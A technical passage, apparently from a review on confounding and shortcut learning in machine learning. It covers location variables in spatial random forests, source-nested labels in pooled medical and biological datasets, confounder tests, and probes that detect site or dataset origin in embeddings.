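*Spatial prediction of environmental processes using random forests* compared several ways of adding spatial information, though not RF-GLS. One uses spatial basis functions, which are smooth bumps centred on the points of a grid. Each bump is a predictor that is highest at its centre and falls to zero at a fixed distance. The researchers used up to three grids, with 25, 81 and 289 bumps, so a forest could represent both broad and fine patterns.

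One study simulated outcomes at the locations of 3,223 households in Blantyre, Malawi, with three causes of residual autocorrelation and two levels of noise. Kriging a random forest's residuals worked best when the cause was a missing smooth predictor or an influence from neighbouring places, but poorly when the predictors had different effects in different districts. Forests fitted only to nearby data did well when effects differed between districts and poorly in the other two cases. Basis functions always improved on the ordinary forest and were consistently close to the best method.

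The researchers then predicted indoor PM2.5 measurements from the same households, using five random splits into 80% training and 20% test data.

| Method | Typical error (µg/m³) | Computing time in a simulated example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 15.33 | 16 seconds |
| Forest with kriged residuals | 14.99 | 21 seconds |
| Forest with basis functions | 14.33 | about 4 minutes |
| Forests fitted to nearby data | 14.03 | about 70 minutes |

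Random splits suit this study because the 3,950 households that needed predictions were in the same neighbourhoods as the measured ones. Random splits don't test how well the model predicts in unsurveyed neighbourhoods, where relying on the bumps could be a problem because they, like coordinates, could identify training households.

Location may also have partly stood for the survey date, because the teams visited each household on only one day and usually covered neighbouring clusters at about the same time. Weather and month were the most important predictors, and the researchers could not separate the effects of place and date. If the location effect was higher in one district, that might therefore partly reflect the weather in the week of the survey. This would help to predict what a monitor would have shown on the day, but could mislead someone who used the predictions to measure long-term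 exposure.

### When location absorbs a real effect

Spatial confounding is a problem for an analyst who wants to know how much rainfall affects plants, and not just where the plants are. If an unmeasured cause varies in space along with rainfall, the data may not show which of them is responsible. Leaving location out of the model can attribute the other cause's effect to rainfall, while removing all spatial variation can remove rainfall's own effect.

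Suppose rainfall is the sum of a broad gradient $g$, with a variance of 3, and local variation $l$, with a variance of 1. Soil depth follows the gradient exactly, and the number of species is twice the rainfall plus three times the soil depth:

$$Y = 2(g+l)+3g$$

The true effect of rainfall is 2. A regression on rainfall alone gives 2 + 3 × 3/4 = 4.25, because the estimate includes much of the soil's effect. If the ecologist removes the broad gradient from only the species counts and regresses what is left on rainfall, the result is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, because this also removes most of rainfall's own effect. Removing the gradient from both variables gives the correct 2, because it compares places that differ only in local rainfall.

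That last method works only if soil depth is unrelated to local rainfall. If soil depth were $g+0.5l$, the species count would be $5g+3.5l$, and removing the gradient from both variables would give 3.5. The counts would be the same if rainfall's true effect were 3.5 and soil depth followed only the gradient, with an effect of 1.5. No analysis of rainfall and species counts could distinguish the two cases.

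Huang (2026), in *The Spatial Confounding Endgame*, worked out when spatial data can reveal an effect, for a broad class of models of smoothly varying quantities. The effect can be recovered, with ever greater precision as data accumulate, under three conditions:

- New data must keep showing finer detail. A larger map at the same resolution is not enough.
- The predictor must have enough local variation compared with the unexplained spatial pattern in the outcome. On an ordinary two-dimensional map it can be somewhat smoother than that pattern, but only up to a definite limit.
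- The link between the predictor and the unmeasured cause must disappear at fine scales, as it does when soil depth follows only the broad gradient.

Analysts can check the first condition from the study design and estimate whether the second holds, but they cannot test the third with spatial data. The limits are severe for many real datasets. Huang proves that on a regular grid of fixed resolution, even the sign of the effect is undetermined unless the analyst knows more about the unexplained variation or assumes a particular form for the confounding. The sign is also undetermined when the predictor is measured only at a fixed set of stations. These results hold for every method that uses the same data and assumptions, including neural networks. Analysts then need other information, such as repeated measurements over time.

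Good predictions do not resolve the question either. In the boosted models, for example, the function of the coordinates absorbed part of the neighbour effect. According to *Flexible nonlinear spatial autoregressive models under spatial confounding*, both explanations fit the data equally well, so predictive accuracy cannot distinguish them. Testing in a new region has a similar limit. If soil depth and rainfall are correlated there too, the inflated slope of 4.25 will predict better than the true slope of 2. If they are not, the inflated slope will predict badly, even though the model contains no coordinates.

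### Deciding whether to keep them

For prediction, the analyst can start with a model that has no location variables and plot a variogram of its errors on held-out samples to see whether errors at neighbouring samples are alike. Moran's I is a less reliable guide. In *Investigating Moran's I Properties for Spatial Machine Learning*, Nowosad and Meyer trained random forests on 300 simulated maps and found that Moran's I was much lower for errors at the sampled points than for errors over the whole map. On the maps with the finest patterns, it was close to zero at the sampled points even though the errors were autocorrelated across the map. Sampled points are farther apart than neighbouring map cells, so they miss short-range patterns. Missing these patterns matters less for deciding whether to keep location variables than for judging a finished map, because location variables can recover only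 patterns wide enough to include several samples.

The table applies to coordinates, distances to corners or samples, and basis functions, but not to predictors such as elevation or distance to a river, which may themselves affect the outcome. Its recommendations for maps and new regions come mainly from the simulations by Milà and colleagues, and those for later periods from the German groundwater wells.

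| Intended use | Sampling pattern | Residual autocorrelation | Location variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the sampled area | Even or random | Strong | Keep, and compare with RF-GLS or kriged residuals |
| Map of the sampled area | Even or random | Weak or absent | Drop, since they add little and may do slight harm |
| Map of the sampled area | Loosely clustered | Strong | Keep only if they reduce the error on kNNDM folds or a random test sample |
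| Map of the sampled area | Loosely clustered | Weak or absent | Drop |
| Map of the sampled area | Tightly clustered | Any | Drop, and try RF-GLS |
| Map of a new region | Any | Any | Drop |
| Later periods at the same sites | Repeated measurements at every site | Lasting differences between sites | Keep if they reduce the error in held-out periods |
| Estimate of a predictor's effect | Any | Any | Report results with and without them, and justify the assumption about fine-scale confounding |

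## Checking whether the label can be predicted from the data source

An analyst who knows which hospital, laboratory or website supplied each sample can use those records alone to work out how high a model could score by recognising the source. This works even though such sources have no variogram and the distances between them rarely mean anything.

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 100 X-rays. At hospital A, 90 of the patients have a disease, and at hospital B only 10 do. A model that recognises the hospital and nothing else gives every X-ray from A the same high score and every X-ray from B the same low one. Such a model produces many ties, which count half towards the AUC:

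$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{+}>s_{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{+}=s_{-})$$

Here $s_{+}$ is the score of a random ill patient and $s_{-}$ that of a random healthy one. The ill patient comes from A with probability 0.9 and the healthy one from B with probability 0.9, so the first term is 0.81. They tie if they come from the same hospital, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50.

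### Hospitals in chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case that is nearly as extreme. The researchers trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They also tested it on X-rays from Indiana, which were not in the training data.

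| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Ranking the combined test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC of 0.931 is only a modest improvement on this, and its scores within each hospital are a better guide to how well it detects pneumonia.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for at least 99.95% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A single hospital can also contain several sources. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers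 and had pneumonia rates of 41.1% and 32.8% respectively.

To find out whether pneumonia detectors use such cues, Zech and colleagues drew several sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied. When the rates were equal, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals together and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals together but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than the recognition test that the network relies on such cues, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there.

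The original network, trained on both hospitals, did no worse in Indiana than the networks trained on either hospital alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. Combining the hospitals' data had therefore inflated the reported score without visibly harming the model's performance elsewhere.

The patient numbers in the 2008 KDD Cup are an earlier example of records that predict the label. Perlich and colleagues noticed that all 18 cancer patients with numbers above 4,000,000 were below 4,870,000, and that only three healthy patients were in that range. Splitting the highest range at 4,870,000 gives four ranges. Based on the published rates, ranking patients by these ranges alone would give an AUC of about 0.95. The team found that the pattern also held in the competition's test data.

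### Six checks on a pooled collection

In these examples, both hospitals had ill and healthy patients. Collections that pool many studies can be worse, because each study may have examined only one or two conditions. A label is nested in its sources when it occurs in only one or a few of them. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) examines this problem in MusMorph, a public database with 5,814 scans of adult mouse skulls from 23 studies.

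They trained one network to distinguish mutant mice from controls and another to identify which of 16 genes was listed in a mutant's record. On randomly chosen test mice, the first network had an accuracy of 0.872 (422 controls and mutants) and the second 0.848 (132 mutants). Even the mistakes looked sensible, since in six of its 20 errors the second network confused members of the Sprouty family, three related genes that might well affect the skull in similar ways.

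Schuler and Schuler then applied six checks, which need only the models' predictions and records of each sample's origin. None of the checks is new, but together they let a reviewer audit the network without retraining it.

| Check | What the analyst does | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Label-source nesting | Counts the samples of each label in each source | Whether the model uses the source |
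| Provenance-only baseline | Trains a classifier on origin records alone | How much of the model's accuracy comes from origin |
| Within-source evaluation | Compares only samples from the same source | Whether the remaining accuracy reflects the condition or other differences within the source |
| Own-source concentration | Counts predictions and errors that stay among the labels of the sample's own source | Whether the model recognises the source, since a model that recognises the condition would stay there too |
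| Error pattern | Compares the errors with the labels available in each source | Whether errors within a source come from real resemblance or shared origin |
| Consistency | Compares the errors on the validation and test sets | Whether the pattern would recur in data from new sources |

**Nesting.** Entropy can summarise the table of counts. It measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1. The uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once the source $S$ is known is

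$$H(Y\mid S)=-\sum_{s}p(s)\sum_{y}p(y\mid s)\log_2 p(y\mid s)$$

In the two-hospital example, the label has an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to 0.47 once the hospital is known. For the mouse genes, knowing the study reduced the label's entropy from 3.86 bits to 1.21, a fall of 69%. Each gene label came from a single study, and six were the only label in their study. The controls came from several studies, but 78% of them came from four surveys of natural variation that included no mutants.

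A classifier given only the study distinguished controls from mutants with an accuracy of 0.874, slightly better than the network given the skull data. In the gene task, a classifier given the study, strain, sex, life phase, treatment and number of mutated gene copies reached 0.720, compared with the network's 0.848. This difference of 0.128 cannot be attributed to biology, because the network could also have used unrecorded aspects of origin, such as the scanner. The similar accuracies in the first task do not prove that the network recognised studies.

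Checking performance within sources gave the clearest evidence against the control-versus-mutant network. Its specificity, the share of controls it correctly classified as controls, was 0.80 over the whole test set. The network misclassified only 7 of 158 controls from the surveys without mutants, but 36 of 53 from studies that also contributed mutants, a specificity of 0.32. A network that had learned what mutant skulls look like should have classified normal ones correctly in both groups.

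The AUC was 0.73 for mice from the nine studies that had both controls and mutants in the test set, and 0.99 for the other test mice. The 0.73 still includes comparisons between mice from different studies. In the three studies with more than five test controls, the AUCs within each study were 0.59, 0.77 and 0.85, so the network distinguished some mutants from their own study's controls.

The gene network chose a label from the correct study for 130 of the 132 mice. Of its 20 errors, 18 confused genes that shared both a study and a mouse strain. Only 8 of the 120 possible pairs of genes shared both, so about two errors would have been of this kind if each had fallen at random on one of the other 15 labels. The confusion of Sprouty genes, though it seems sensible, is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned any biology. One study had bred mutations in all three on the same strains,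 so a network that recognised only study and strain would confuse them too.

On the test set, the network did worst on the gene *Spry4*, usually mistaking it for one of its two relatives, but on the validation set this happened with *Spry2*. Most genes had fewer than ten test mice, too few to show which genes resemble each other.

Replacing the network did not solve the problem, which comes from how the collection was put together. A conventional classifier based on 94 anatomical points scored 0.829 at telling controls from mutants on the full test set, but close to chance in the studies that had both. The genes it predicted also tended to come from the correct study.

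### Matching controls and mutants

Schuler and Schuler next built a smaller dataset in which a mouse's recorded origin could not be used to predict whether it was a mutant. They grouped mice by study, strain and life phase, and sampled equal numbers of controls and mutants of each sex within every group. This left 924 mice in 16 groups from seven studies. A classifier given only these records performed at chance, as intended.

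They retrained the network on these mice three times. Its AUC, averaged over the groups, was between 0.77 and 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the best classifier based on anatomical points. In two of the three runs, the confidence interval for the difference included zero. When they held out whole studies, the network's average AUC was only 0.63 to 0.65, and simpler classifiers did about as well.

The result for held-out studies does not show that the remaining signal was a shortcut, because even a model that had learned real anatomy might fail on a new gene. Mutations in different genes can change the skull in different ways. In the study of the *Shh* gene, for example, the mutants were larger than their controls, while in other studies they were smaller or about the same size. The network distinguished the *Shh* mutants from their controls when it had trained on some of these mice, but its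 AUC fell below 0.5 when that study was held out.

The network's success within studies is also ambiguous, because the mice were imaged on three scanners and the database does not record which scanner took each image. If a laboratory scanned its mutants and controls in different sessions, the network could have learned the difference between sessions. Matching would not remove that difference unless someone had recorded it.

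### Why complete nesting leaves no answer

Suppose each source supplies only one label and each label comes from only one source. There is then a one-to-one rule $g$ that turns the source $s_i$ of any sample into its label, so that $y_i=g(s_i)$. Let $f$ be any classifier that predicts the label from the image $x_i$. Running the rule backwards turns its output into a prediction of the source, $h(x_i)=g^{-1}(f(x_i))$. For every sample,

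$$f(x_i)=y_i\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h(x_i)=s_i$$

A predicted label is therefore correct exactly when the source it implies is correct. A model that perfectly recognises the mutation gives the same answer for every sample as one that perfectly recognises the laboratory, so any accuracy, AUC or table of errors calculated from their answers is the same for both.

Analysing the images directly cannot separate the explanations either. Suppose a measurement of the skull depends on the mutation with strength $a$ and on the laboratory with strength $b$:

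$$x_i=a\,y_i+b\,s_i+\text{noise}$$

If one laboratory supplied all the mutants (coded 1) and another all the controls (coded 0), then $s_i=y_i$ for every mouse, and the equation becomes $x_i=(a+b)\,y_i+\text{noise}$. If the mutants' skulls measure 0.5 mm less on average, the data fit $a=-0.5$ and $b=0$ exactly as well as $a=0$ and $b=-0.5$. Collecting thousands more mice in the same way would only make the estimate of $a+b$ more precise.

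The analyst needs another kind of information, such as a few controls from the laboratory with the mutants. Scanning the same skulls in both laboratories would also help, because it would measure the scanner's part of $b$ directly. Schuler and Schuler recommend that each contributing study deposit about as many controls as mutants, and that curators publish a table of every recorded variable by source.

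Nesting is often incomplete. In the mouse data, one study contributed three genes and another seven, so comparisons within those two studies are informative. The other six genes were each the only one in their study, so they have no such comparison. If several studies supply only mutants and several others only controls, leaving out whole studies can detect a model that has memorised each study's label, but not one that relies on a cue shared by all the mutant studies.

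The mouse collection is an extreme case of nesting, and the audit has not been tried on a collection with weaker nesting. The audit also has no threshold above which nesting is too strong to ignore.

### Benchmarks that use the source as the label

In some public test collections, the task is to recognise the source. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traced the origins of all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for classifying time series. In 14 of them, the label is the person, animal or other source that produced the recording. Three of these come from an experiment on whether measurements such as airway pressure could reveal bleeding in pigs, but their labels in the archive identify which of 52 pigs produced each recording.

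In another 13 datasets, the label comes from a detail of the recording. In one, all the heartbeat recordings come from the same person, and the label is which of two dates each was made on. A method that recognises sources and dates well will therefore score well on these tasks, but the same ability can make a medical model fail at a new hospital.

One of the archive's muscle-signal datasets also shows complete nesting. Its task is to identify five people, but each was recorded in only one session. A high score could mean that the classifier recognises people or that it recognises sessions, for instance from how the electrodes were attached that day. Recording everyone on a second day would make it possible to tell which.

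Swelam and colleagues also found 41 datasets whose test samples were not independent of the training samples. In 17 of these, the test set contained exact copies of training series, which in one case made up 67 of the 180 test series. For 65 datasets, the records were too incomplete to check whether training and test data shared a source, so 41 is a minimum.

### Auditing each recorded attribute

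A hospital dataset may come with dozens of recorded attributes, such as scanner, year, department and patient age. An attribute can become a shortcut only if it helps to predict the label and the model can recover it from its input. *Data AUDIT* (2023) introduced a check that measures both for images, and Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, extended it to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. For an attribute $A$ and label $Y$, the two measures are based on

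$$\text{utility}=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A),\qquad \text{detectability}=H(A)-H(A\mid\hat{A})$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the attribute as predicted from the image by a classifier trained for that purpose. Utility is the reduction in uncertainty that the nesting check also uses, and in the two-hospital example it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The published scores include a correction for chance and for the number of categories.

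Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height and width should carry no medical information, but they can reveal the camera or clinic. The original dimensions were easy to detect even though the researchers had resized every picture to the same size. An audit limited to patient characteristics such as age and sex would have missed the three attributes with the highest scores.

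Detectability can be misleading when the label is visible in the image. In the two-hospital example, a network that detects only the disease could predict hospital A for every ill patient and B for every healthy one, and be right 90% of the time. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate attribute classifiers for ill and healthy patients. However, Drenkow and colleagues describe pooling the predictions before scoring them, which can bring the problem back. If one classifier always predicts A for the ill and the other always predicts B for the healthy, their pooled predictions will again be right 90% of the time, even though neither uses the images. Scoring the ill and healthy patients separately avoids this.

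Conditioning on the label is wrong when the label is a consequence of the input, such as when a model predicts death from hospital records. Suppose severe injury and infection are unrelated but both can be fatal. Among patients who died, those without a severe injury are more likely to have had an infection, so selecting on death creates a link between them. In such cases, G-AUDIT uses a single classifier for all patients.

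The scores rank attributes but do not measure how much each could harm a model's performance. To estimate this, Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial mark to the images and make it agree with the label just often enough to match an attribute's measured utility. They train a model on the marked images and test it on images where the mark always indicates the wrong label. For the skin lesions, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough worst case, because a real attribute is usually harder to detect than the mark, and its relationship with the disease seldom reverses completely at a new clinic.

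A doctor still has to judge the result. Age, for example, has some utility and detectability, but it may be a legitimate sign of risk. The audit also scores attributes one at a time, so, like the screens for single predictors, it can miss attributes that identify a source only in combination.

### Tests for confounding and the overlap they need

An analyst who suspects a particular attribute can test whether a model's predictions depend on it. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) describes one way to do this, which is to shuffle the labels among samples with the same value of the attribute and train the model again. In the two-hospital example, shuffling within each hospital leaves 90 ill patients at A and 10 at B but breaks any link between an individual X-ray and its label. A model that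 can recognise the hospital will still reach an AUC of about 0.90.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried this on a study that used phone sensors to detect Parkinson's disease from the way people walk. The patients were mostly older than the healthy volunteers, and age also affects walking. The original AUC was above 0.81, and it was still about 0.7 after they shuffled the labels among people of the same sex and similar age. When they repeated the test on people matched for age and sex, the AUC after shuffling fell to about 0.5.

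This test can give a false positive. A year later, most of the same team (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) proved in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* that the score after shuffling measures the attribute's contribution correctly only if the attribute accounts for the whole link between features and labels. Suppose the X-rays show the disease perfectly and carry no trace of the hospital. An ill patient comes from A with probability 0.9, where the shuffled label is "ill" 90% of the time, and from B with probability 0.1, where it is "ill" 10% of the time. The visible disease therefore matches the shuffled label with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the AUC is also 0.82. The test would indicate strong confounding by hospital, even though no model could recognise the hospital from the X-rays. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical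 supervised classification problems* (2019) found the same kind of false positive in an experiment where label and attribute were strongly correlated.

A better question is whether the predictions still depend on the source among samples with the same label. Spisak (2021), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, turned it into a "partial confounder test", which does not require retraining:

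1. Estimate how the attribute depends on the label.
2. Rearrange the attribute's values among the samples many times in a way that preserves this dependence.
3. Calculate how much of the variation in the model's predictions the real values explain, and how much each rearrangement explains.
4. Take as the p-value the share of rearrangements that explain at least as much as the real values.

With two hospitals and a yes-or-no label, this is close to shuffling the hospital names separately among the ill patients and among the healthy ones. The X-rays that show only the disease would pass, because all ill patients would get the same score regardless of hospital.

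Spisak applied the test to a model that predicted autism from brain scans taken at many centres. The centre explained 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis but 16.9% of the variation in the predictions, and the test gave a p-value below 0.0001. Another model predicted intelligence scores from scans taken during a single large project. Its predictions depended on how far into the project each person was scanned, a problem that researchers had hardly discussed before.

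In simulations with 1,000 samples, the test detected an attribute that explained about 4% of the variation in predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 samples, the attribute had to explain about 12% of the variation for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time. A low p-value does not prove that the model uses a shortcut, because if the ill patients at hospital A have more advanced disease than those at hospital B, a good model may give them higher scores for medical reasons.

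Some datasets contain many sources that each have only one label, such as a study with several recordings per person and one diagnosis for each person. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) tests such data by shuffling the diagnoses between people, while giving all of one person's recordings the same new diagnosis. If a model retrained on the shuffled diagnoses can predict them for other recordings of the same people, it must be recognising the people. This shows that the model can learn identities, but not how much the original model relied on them.

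The other methods depend on some overlap between sources and labels.

| Method | Overlap needed | What happens if each source has one label and each label one source |
|---|---|---|
| Scores within each source | Sources with at least two labels | There is nothing to compare within a source |
| Shuffling labels within sources | Sources with at least two labels | The shuffled labels are the same as the originals |
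| Spisak's partial test | Labels from at least two sources | Every rearrangement is the same as the original, so $p=1$ |
| Leave-one-source-out validation | Labels from at least two sources | The held-out label has no training samples |

A p-value of 1 in the third row would mean only that the test had nothing to rearrange, even though it would look reassuring in a report. For the mouse genes, an analyst could shuffle labels within the two studies that examined several genes, but could not use the partial test to check for reliance on the study, because each gene came from only one study. Counting the labels in each source takes a few minutes and shows which of these tests can be informative.

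## Testing whether images and embeddings reveal their origin

An analyst can delete a patient number or a coordinate from a table of predictors, but an embedding has no such column to delete. If a network represents a brain scan as 768 numbers, small differences across many of them may reveal which hospital the scan came from, even though no single number stands for the hospital.

Suppose one hospital's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher than another's on each of 100 numbers in an embedding, and the numbers vary independently and normally within each hospital. A classifier that uses only one of the numbers identifies the hospital with an AUC of 0.56. A classifier that adds up all 100 reaches 0.92, because the hospitals' average totals differ by 0.2 × √100 = 2 standard deviations. Deleting any one number barely lowers this AUC, and deleting half of them lowers it only to 0.84.

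### How to probe for origin

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to recover an attribute, here the origin, from embeddings. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change, and compute an embedding for each sample.
2. Split the samples into training and test sets, keeping everything from one patient together. Otherwise the probe can succeed by recognising patients. Every site must appear in both sets, because the probe cannot name a site it has never seen.
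3. Train a linear classifier to predict the site, and a nonlinear one as well.
4. Correct the score for chance, and average it over many random splits.
5. Shuffle the origins and repeat the procedure, to see what score arises without any real signal.
6. Run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw input.

For the fourth step, Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, uses the formula

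$$d=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{bAcc}-1/K}{1-1/K}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of sites and bAcc is the balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers at each site averaged over the sites. Guessing gives a score of 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. A balanced accuracy of 0.60 gives a score of 0.52 with six sites, but only 0.20 with two.

The shuffling has to preserve any grouping in the data. When Zhang and colleagues tested whether satellite embeddings reveal the location of solar farms, they moved whole blocks of neighbouring farms to other blocks' positions. Shuffling single farms would have destroyed the resemblance between neighbours and made the test too easy to pass. None of their 999 rearrangements did as well as the real locations, so the p-value was 0.001, the lowest possible with that many rearrangements.

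A linear probe alone can falsely suggest that embeddings don't reveal their origin. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers could identify which of nine sites had contributed each brain-activity scan in ADHD-200, a public collection. The classifiers used embeddings from a network called BrainLM, after a standard correction that adjusts the mean and spread of each number in the embeddings at each site. Linear classifiers named the right site for 27% to 29% of the scans, about the same as always guessing the largest site, while a nonlinear classifier was right for 64%.

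The two controls in the last step help explain a high score. Pretraining may have taught the network to represent the site, the architecture may preserve information about the site even with random weights, or the site may already be obvious in the raw data.

### Brain scans and their sites

Rahbar applied both controls to three networks with the same architecture. One was trained on about 41,000 British brain scans, one was trained on CT scans, and one had random weights. The test scans came from ABIDE-I, a set of autism studies with 546 people at six sites, and from six different sites in its successor, ABIDE-II. The table gives the chance-corrected scores for predicting the site from each network's last layer.

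| Input to the probe | ABIDE-I | ABIDE-II |
|---|---|---|
| Network pretrained on brain scans | 0.948 | 0.87 |
| Network pretrained on CT scans | 0.926 | 0.79 |
| Untrained network | 0.956 | 0.88 |
| Raw image shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels | 0.95 | not tested |

The untrained network and a shrunken image too coarse to show much anatomy both did as well as the trained network, so its score of 0.948 isn't evidence that it learned to recognise site. The shrunken image scored only 0.33 for sex and explained 7% of the variation in age. Its site score comes from a single split of 331 people, and such scores can vary by 0.03 to 0.05 between splits, so the four ABIDE-I results are too close to rank.

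These controls show that the scans already contain the signal, so anyone who wants to get rid of it has to alter the scans, use a training objective that discards site information, or remove it from the finished embeddings. Cleaner training data might have prevented the signal if pretraining had created it.

Sites also recruit different people, but differences in age, sex and diagnosis explained little of the result. After Rahbar removed their effects from the embeddings, the site score in the deep layers kept at least 95% of its value. Unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved their heads, could still contribute to the score.

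Averaging over splits mattered more for the medical targets. On one split, an intermediate layer of the brain-pretrained network scored 0.241 for autism, compared with 0.084 for the untrained network. Averaged over 50 splits, the difference was only 0.023.

Pretraining can still strengthen the signal in other networks. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) probed 4,167 brain scans from 17 public datasets. One large network identified the dataset with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 with random weights and 0.95 after pretraining. Most of the information was again available without a network, since 26 simple measurements, such as brightness percentiles and voxel size, reached 0.92.

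Differences between sites can also explain a result that appears to be medical. Tao and colleagues used BrainLM's embeddings to distinguish young people with ADHD from controls with 65% to 68% accuracy. Two of the nine sites contributed only controls. Based on the published counts, guessing the larger group at each site would be correct for 509 of the 760 participants, or 67%. Always guessing "control" would be correct for 64%.

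The researchers then used embeddings from a second network, SwiFT, and took controls from one site and patients from another. Accuracy rose to 100%, and stayed there when they swapped the two sites' roles. Within each site alone it was 77% and 72%, where always answering "control" would give about 72% and 73%. Since the classifiers could hardly detect ADHD within a site, the perfect scores must have come from differences between the sites. A probe for site cannot by itself provide this evidence that the classifiers relied on those differences.

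### Solar farms and their coordinates

Location can be expressed as a number, so a probe can predict it for regions absent from training. Zhang and colleagues kept farms within 25 km of each other in the same fold. Besides AlphaEarth, they tested two versions of TESSERA, which summarises a year of radar and optical satellite data. As controls, they used raw Sentinel-2 satellite measurements from either the central pixel of each farm or a patch of nine pixels.

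| Input | Numbers per farm | Mean error (km) | Mean error, countries weighted equally (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 180 | 333 |
| TESSERA v1.1 | 128 | 236 | 614 |
| TESSERA v1 | 128 | 257 | 676 |
| Raw, nine pixels | 117 | 381 | 807 |
| Raw, central pixel | 13 | 392 | 815 |

Because most of the farms are in Spain, the ordinary mean mostly measures accuracy there. Weighting each country equally makes the errors roughly two or more times as large, though AlphaEarth's is still the lowest. It also makes the results less certain, because Portugal and Romania have only two farms each. When the researchers left Spain out of the training data, AlphaEarth's mean error for Spanish farms ranged from 232 to 633 km, depending on the kind of probe.

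The raw controls are weaker than Rahbar's. AlphaEarth and TESSERA condense a whole year of observations, while the controls contain at most 117 measurements. The timing of snow or spring growth could reveal latitude, for example, but a raw control would need the same year of data to show it. The comparison also lacks an untrained network. It therefore cannot show whether training put the location information into the embeddings.

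### Naming the dataset

Computer-vision researchers have long used the same kind of test on collections of photographs. In 2011, Torralba and Efros introduced the game "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier used simple image descriptors to guess which of 12 collections a picture came from. The classifier did well above chance, which should have been hard if each collection were an unbiased sample of the visual world.

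Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three much larger web collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp). Their network correctly classified 84.7% of new images by collection, compared with 33.3% by guessing. Twenty people with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse the training images without a time limit. A linear probe reached 76.2% on features from a network trained on other images without dataset labels.

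As a control, Liu and He also divided one collection at random into three pretend datasets. A network could memorise which dataset each training image belonged to, but it classified new images correctly only a third of the time. The success with real collections therefore came from differences between them, not from the test procedure.

It is less clear what those differences are. Adding noise, blurring the images or reducing their resolution still left accuracies of 68% to 81%, so Liu and He concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute the differences to the images' original sizes. Each collection has its own typical sizes, and resizing every image to 224 × 224 pixels leaves slightly different patterns depending on the original size. They gave trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless computer-generated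 textures measuring 100 × 100 pixels, and the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp, which has many images of about that size.

In another test, they shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224. Accuracy fell from between 84% and 87% to between 68% and 72%, which is still about twice the chance level. They also grouped the images by content without using the dataset labels, and the groups matched the collections for only 47% of images. A linear probe on features from the same network reached 67% accuracy. A classifier can therefore find differences between the collections in those features, even though the collections are not the main groups. Original size explains a good deal of the separation, and the rest could come from content or processing.

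Origin was even easier to detect in brain-wave recordings. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, used a probe on embeddings from five pretrained models to distinguish a Western dataset from a Korean one. The AUC was 1.000 for every model, even after Zare compressed each embedding to 50 numbers. With shuffled labels, the average AUC was between 0.488 and 0.506. The datasets differ in equipment, patients and preparation, so the perfect score cannot show which of these differences the probe detected.

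The same embeddings were much less informative about disease. In the Korean data, they distinguished healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.68, while simple hand-made features reached 0.73. In a separate comparison, an untrained copy of one model scored higher on this task than the pretrained version (0.667 against 0.570).

### Adding mammograms from other sources

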